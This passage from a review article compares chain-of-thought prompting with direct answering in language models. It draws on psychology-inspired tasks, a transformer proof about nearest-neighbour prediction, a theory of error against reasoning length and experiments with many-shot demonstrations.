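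When Liu and colleagues told GPT-4o to use such pairs, its accuracy with CoT reached only 68.4%. Direct answering scored 94.0% on the same small sample, still about 26 points higher. Liu and colleagues instead compare the result with 87.5%, the direct-answering score on the full set of questions. Having GPT-4o propose five lines of thought and vote on them did no better, at 64.6%.

The steering prompts for the vehicles worked far better, presumably because finding a matching plate gives the answer immediately. Here the model would have to compare every pair in a new string with the 77 pairs in a sample like the printed one, and language models don't read text letter by letter. Comparing pairs can also miss a changed letter, because the altered string may still contain only familiar pairs.

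The new strings also rule out lookup as the explanation for direct answering's success. GPT-4o must have learned something general about each grammar that it did not use when it wrote out its reasoning. On the simplest grammars, which had three points instead of six, both methods scored 100%. With four points, direct answering scored 83.7% and chain-of-thought prompting 66.5%.

### Faces

People who describe a face in words can become worse at recognising it, an effect psychologists call verbal overshadowing. In the original experiment, participants watched a video of a bank robbery. Later, 64% of those who had not described the robber picked out his face, compared with 38% of those who had.

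For the version given to models, Liu and colleagues generated 500 problems with artificial faces. Each problem had a picture of one person and five candidate pictures, one of which showed the same person. All the faces in a problem matched the same description of seven features, such as age group, eye colour and hair length, so the description alone couldn't identify the right one. All six models did worse with CoT, although the difference was not significant for one. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 64.0% to 51.2%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 97.8% to 94.8%. Two smaller models scored below the 20% expected from guessing because they often answered that all the pictures showed the same person.

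If CoT does badly on faces because words can't capture the differences between them, it should do less harm when the differences are easy to describe. Liu and colleagues tested this with 100 problems in which the candidates had different descriptions. GPT-4o scored 61% when answering directly and only 32% with CoT, and the gap more than doubled. They present this as evidence that the effect generalises, but it is hard to reconcile with their explanation, because a model that wrote down "grey curly hair" should have been able to use that description.

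The models also had the original picture as input, whereas people had to remember the robber, so a poor description could not have replaced a fading memory in the same way. The evidence that CoT hurts performance on faces is therefore stronger than the evidence for the cause.

### Logic, apartments and tilted cups

The logic task used pairs of statements. The first had the form "If A, then it is always the case that B". The second was either "A, but it is not the case that B", which contradicts the first, or just "It is not the case that B", which doesn't. People who try to explain how contradictory statements could both be true become worse at noticing the contradiction.

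CoT raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 53.2% to 93.9% on one set of sentences and from 51.4% to 94.3% on another. Its direct answers were hardly better than guesses, which left a lot of room for improvement. Llama 3.1 70B also had low direct accuracy and gained from CoT. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus had higher direct accuracy than those two, and lost several points with CoT on both sets. Liu and colleagues suggest that models have seen plenty of formal logic in their training, whereas the original experiment recruited people untrained in it. That could explain GPT-4o's gain but not why Gemini and Opus lost accuracy.

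For the apartment task, each model read 80 statements about each of four apartments and chose the best one. The correct answer was the apartment with the highest average rating, based on GPT-4o's ratings of how much each statement would matter to a typical tenant. People do badly at such choices when they have to rely on memory, but a model has all 320 statements in its context and can add up the good and bad points. Chain-of-thought prompting raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy by 10 to 14 points at all three levels of difficulty. GPT-4o gained 7 points when the best apartment was clearly ahead and otherwise lost 1 or 2. Llama fell from 42% to 6% on the hardest level, but this is weak evidence about its reasoning because it often failed to return an answer.

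In the cup task, the models had to choose how much water to put in one glass so that it would spill at the same angle as another. People do this better by imagining the movement than by thinking in words. All the models scored between 31% and 42%, compared with 25% for guessing, and none of the differences was significant. But with only 100 problems, the test could easily have missed a real difference of several points.

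### How unusual the losses are

Liu and colleagues chose tasks from psychology, hoping to find failures of CoT more efficiently than by trying tasks at random. They tested this approach against 378 comparisons of direct answering and CoT, covering 14 models and many standard benchmarks, from a large survey by Sprague and colleagues (2025). That survey, *To CoT or not to CoT?*, had found that CoT helps mainly with mathematics and symbolic reasoning and can lower accuracy in areas such as text classification.

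The paper's own six tasks gave 50 comparisons between CoT and direct answering. Of 100,000 random samples of 50 comparisons from the survey, none had an average loss from CoT at least as large, and only 11 had at least as many comparisons in which CoT did worse.

The average hides large differences between tasks. CoT lowered accuracy by an average of only 0.3 percentage points across 47 comparisons, because GPT-4o's and Llama's gains on logic almost cancelled out the losses elsewhere. This figure excludes the three vehicle results, which the published tables give in passes rather than accuracy. The number of losses is more informative than the average, since CoT did worse in 17 of the 18 comparisons on vehicles, letter strings and faces, but in only 13 of the 32 on the other tasks.

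The calculation also treats the 50 results as independent, although they come from only six tasks. If a task is hard to do in words, several models will probably fail on it. The survey comparison is good evidence that these six tasks are unusual, but much weaker evidence that another task taken from psychology would be, since only three of the six showed consistent harm.

### Copying one neighbour or combining several

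Lookup is a special case of K-nearest-neighbour prediction, a standard method that labels a new item by finding the K most similar labelled items and taking a majority vote. With K = 1, it copies the label of the closest match, which on the vehicle list is the same vehicle. Wu and Cao (2026) studied which versions of this method a very small transformer can carry out with and without intermediate steps, in *One-Layer Transformers Provably Learn In-Context K-Nearest Neighbor Prediction*.

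Earlier work had shown that a transformer with one layer can learn to copy the nearest label directly. Wu and Cao prove that the same network can't always get the majority right for K = 3, 5 or any larger odd number, provided there are at least two more labelled items than K. The proof is easiest to follow for K = 3. In a single step, the network adds up weighted votes, and an item's weight doesn't depend on where the other items are. Take three items, a, b and c, with a the closest to the new item:

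1. Suppose these are the three nearest items, and b and c have the opposite label to a. The majority is with b and c, so their combined weight must be greater than a's.
2. Now put two other items even closer, one with each label, and leave a, b and c where they were. The three nearest items are now the two newcomers and a, so a has the deciding vote. Its weight must be greater than the combined weight of b and c, which should no longer count.

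The two conditions can't both hold, because the weights of a, b and c are the same in each case. With intermediate steps, the network can avoid this problem by processing one neighbour at a time. At each step, it finds the closest unused item, adds its label (+1 or −1) to a running total, and marks the item as used. After K steps, the sign of the total gives the majority label.

Wu and Cao also trained such networks on random points with random labels, giving each network 40 labelled items:

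| Number of neighbours | Direct | With intermediate steps | Expected from copying the nearest label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 74.7% | 99.8% | 75% |
| 5 | 68.8% | 98.3% | 68.75% |

The last column explains the direct results. The nearest label differs from the majority of three only when both other neighbours disagree with it, which happens a quarter of the time. The networks trained to combine three or five labels directly had evidently learned to copy just one. When tested on finding the single nearest label, they were right at least 99.6% of the time. Adding a second layer or more attention heads (parts of a layer that search the context in parallel) made almost no difference.

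This supports the view that direct answering is enough for lookup, and suggests that CoT should help when an answer depends on several similar cases. In the study by Gema and colleagues, the models that predicted students' grades did compare several similar students in their rationales. But Wu and Cao don't claim that their limit applies to large models, which have many layers. The intermediate steps in their networks are also lists of numbers rather than sentences, so they can't drift off topic the way written reasoning can.

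The limit also wouldn't prevent a small network from handling the redrawn labels described earlier. All previous appearances of a vehicle match it equally well, so the network could weight them equally and average them in one step. The difficulty arises only when neighbours are at different distances.

### When another step adds more error than it removes

Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, treat a question as a choice among N possible answers. They argue that the error of a direct answer is proportional to N^(2/d), where d is roughly the number of independent ways the questions vary. CoT replaces this choice with a series of smaller ones. With n steps of m options each, so that mⁿ = N, the total error is proportional to n × m^(2/d).

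Suppose that N is 64 and d is 4, so that each error is proportional to the square root of the number of options:

| Steps | Options at each step | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (direct answer) | 64 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 8 | 5.7 |
| 3 | 4 | 6.0 |
| 6 | 2 | 8.5 |

Two steps are best here, and six are worse than none. In general, the error is lowest when each step has about e^(d/2) options, which is 7.4 when d is 4. Adding steps increases the error if each step has fewer options than this, but helps up to a point if each has more. Unlike the argument by Jin and colleagues, this one implies an ideal length. Nadgir and colleagues found the predicted pattern in small transformers trained on artificial logic problems. They also found that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had the lowest error on two sets of mathematics problems when its chain of thought was of intermediate length.

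A vehicle has only two possible classes, so according to this theory extra steps should hurt. But the letter strings and the logic task also had only two possible answers, and with CoT GPT-4o lost 23 points on the letter strings and gained 41 on the logic task. The number of possible answers therefore can't by itself determine which way of answering is better. A yes-or-no question may still require a model to work out several things first.

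The theory also assumes that similar questions tend to have the same answer. Nadgir and colleagues tested this assumption with a network that sorted photographs into groups. When each group contained similar kinds of object, the error rose with the number of groups, as the formula predicts. When they formed the groups at random, the error stayed roughly constant. Arbitrary exceptions break the assumption in the same way, because the vehicles most similar to a jungle vehicle in Class A are in Class B. The theory's apparent success on the vehicle task therefore only weakly supports it. Nadgir and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal number of options is very difficult to calculate for a real task, so nobody can yet use the formula to choose a prompt.

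### Demonstrations that include the reasoning

In most of the experiments so far, the demonstrations gave only questions and answers. Yan and colleagues suggested that this is why extra examples helped direct answering more than CoT. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models up to 128 demonstrations that included a rationale, on mathematics problems and detective stories. For comparison, they gave the models ordinary demonstrations of classification tasks, such as working out what a bank customer wants.

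Non-reasoning models improved steadily on classification with more demonstrations. On problems whose demonstrations included rationales, their results were unstable and often got worse. Reasoning models benefited more from the rationales. Qwen3-14B's accuracy on geometry rose from 66.2% with 16 demonstrations to 73.1% with 128, even though it generated 24% less reasoning. Adding rationales to the examples therefore does not improve CoT in every model. The comparison between kinds of task is less clear, because only the demonstrations for mathematics and detective stories had rationales.

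Chung and colleagues also compared thinking on and off, with the same 128 demonstrations:

| Task | Qwen3-8B, off | Qwen3-8B, on | Qwen3-14B, off | Qwen3-14B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | 62.6% | 67.0% | 65.8% | 73.1% |
| Number theory | 79.8% | 84.6% | 88.2% | 91.3% |
| Detective stories | 66.9% | 69.5% | 72.7% | 72.7% |

In another test, they selected either the most similar or the least similar demonstrations for each question. On the bank customers' messages, the similar ones worked better, as we would expect if the model looks up a close match and copies its label. On geometry, number theory and the detective stories, the similar ones did worse. Two geometry problems can be worded almost identically and still need different methods, so a close match may suggest the wrong method.

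To check whether models learn from the rationales, Chung and colleagues replaced every rationale with the one from the first demonstration and kept the questions and answers. With 16 demonstrations, this made almost no difference on geometry. With 128, Qwen3-8B's score fell by 1.3 points and Qwen3-14B's by 2.5. The percentages imply a test of 479 problems, so the losses are 6 and 12 problems, though Chung and colleagues call them clear drops. The models seem to have used the content of the rationales a little, but most of the benefit of more demonstrations remained without it.

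Demonstrations of this kind could also show a model how to use lookup. The rationale for a repeated vehicle might be "this plate appeared earlier with Class A, so the answer is A". Such demonstrations would be a gentler version of the steering prompts, but Chung and colleagues included no task with repeated items.

### Which task properties predict the winner

The evidence suggests several properties that could help predict which way of answering will do better, with very different levels of support:

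| Property of the task | Likely winner | Support |
|---|---|---|
| The answer follows from explicit steps, such as calculation or deduction | CoT | Strong: many models and benchmarks, though two of five models did worse with CoT on the main logic set |
| Items repeat and keep their labels | Direct | Good for 2024 models without a steering prompt, but from one task |
| The pattern is hard to put into words | Direct | Good that direct answering wins on letter strings and faces; weaker that wording is the reason |
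| The model must state the rule itself | CoT | Moderate: 12 of 14 comparisons with two ordinary models, but reasoning models did worse on hidden game rules |
| The answer depends on several similar cases | CoT | Proved for one-layer networks; untested in large models |
| Odd labels are mistakes to ignore | Whichever follows the rule | The arithmetic is clear, but neither way of answering was consistently less affected by wrong examples |
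| There are few possible answers | Direct | Weak: the yes-or-no tasks gave opposite results |

The evidence for most of these properties comes from comparing tasks that also differ in many other ways. Letter strings and logic problems, for example, differ in subject matter and in how familiar the rules are. Repetition is an exception, because the better method changed between passes through the same list of vehicles, but the number of earlier rationales in the context also grew with each repeat.

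The better method also depends on the model. CoT improved GPT-4o's score on the logic task by 41 points, but choosing it for Gemini 1.5 Pro on that basis would have been a mistake. The letter-string results would likewise have been a poor guide for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Testing both methods on a small set of labelled items, with the same mix of new and repeated cases as the real task, is therefore safer than relying on any row of the table.
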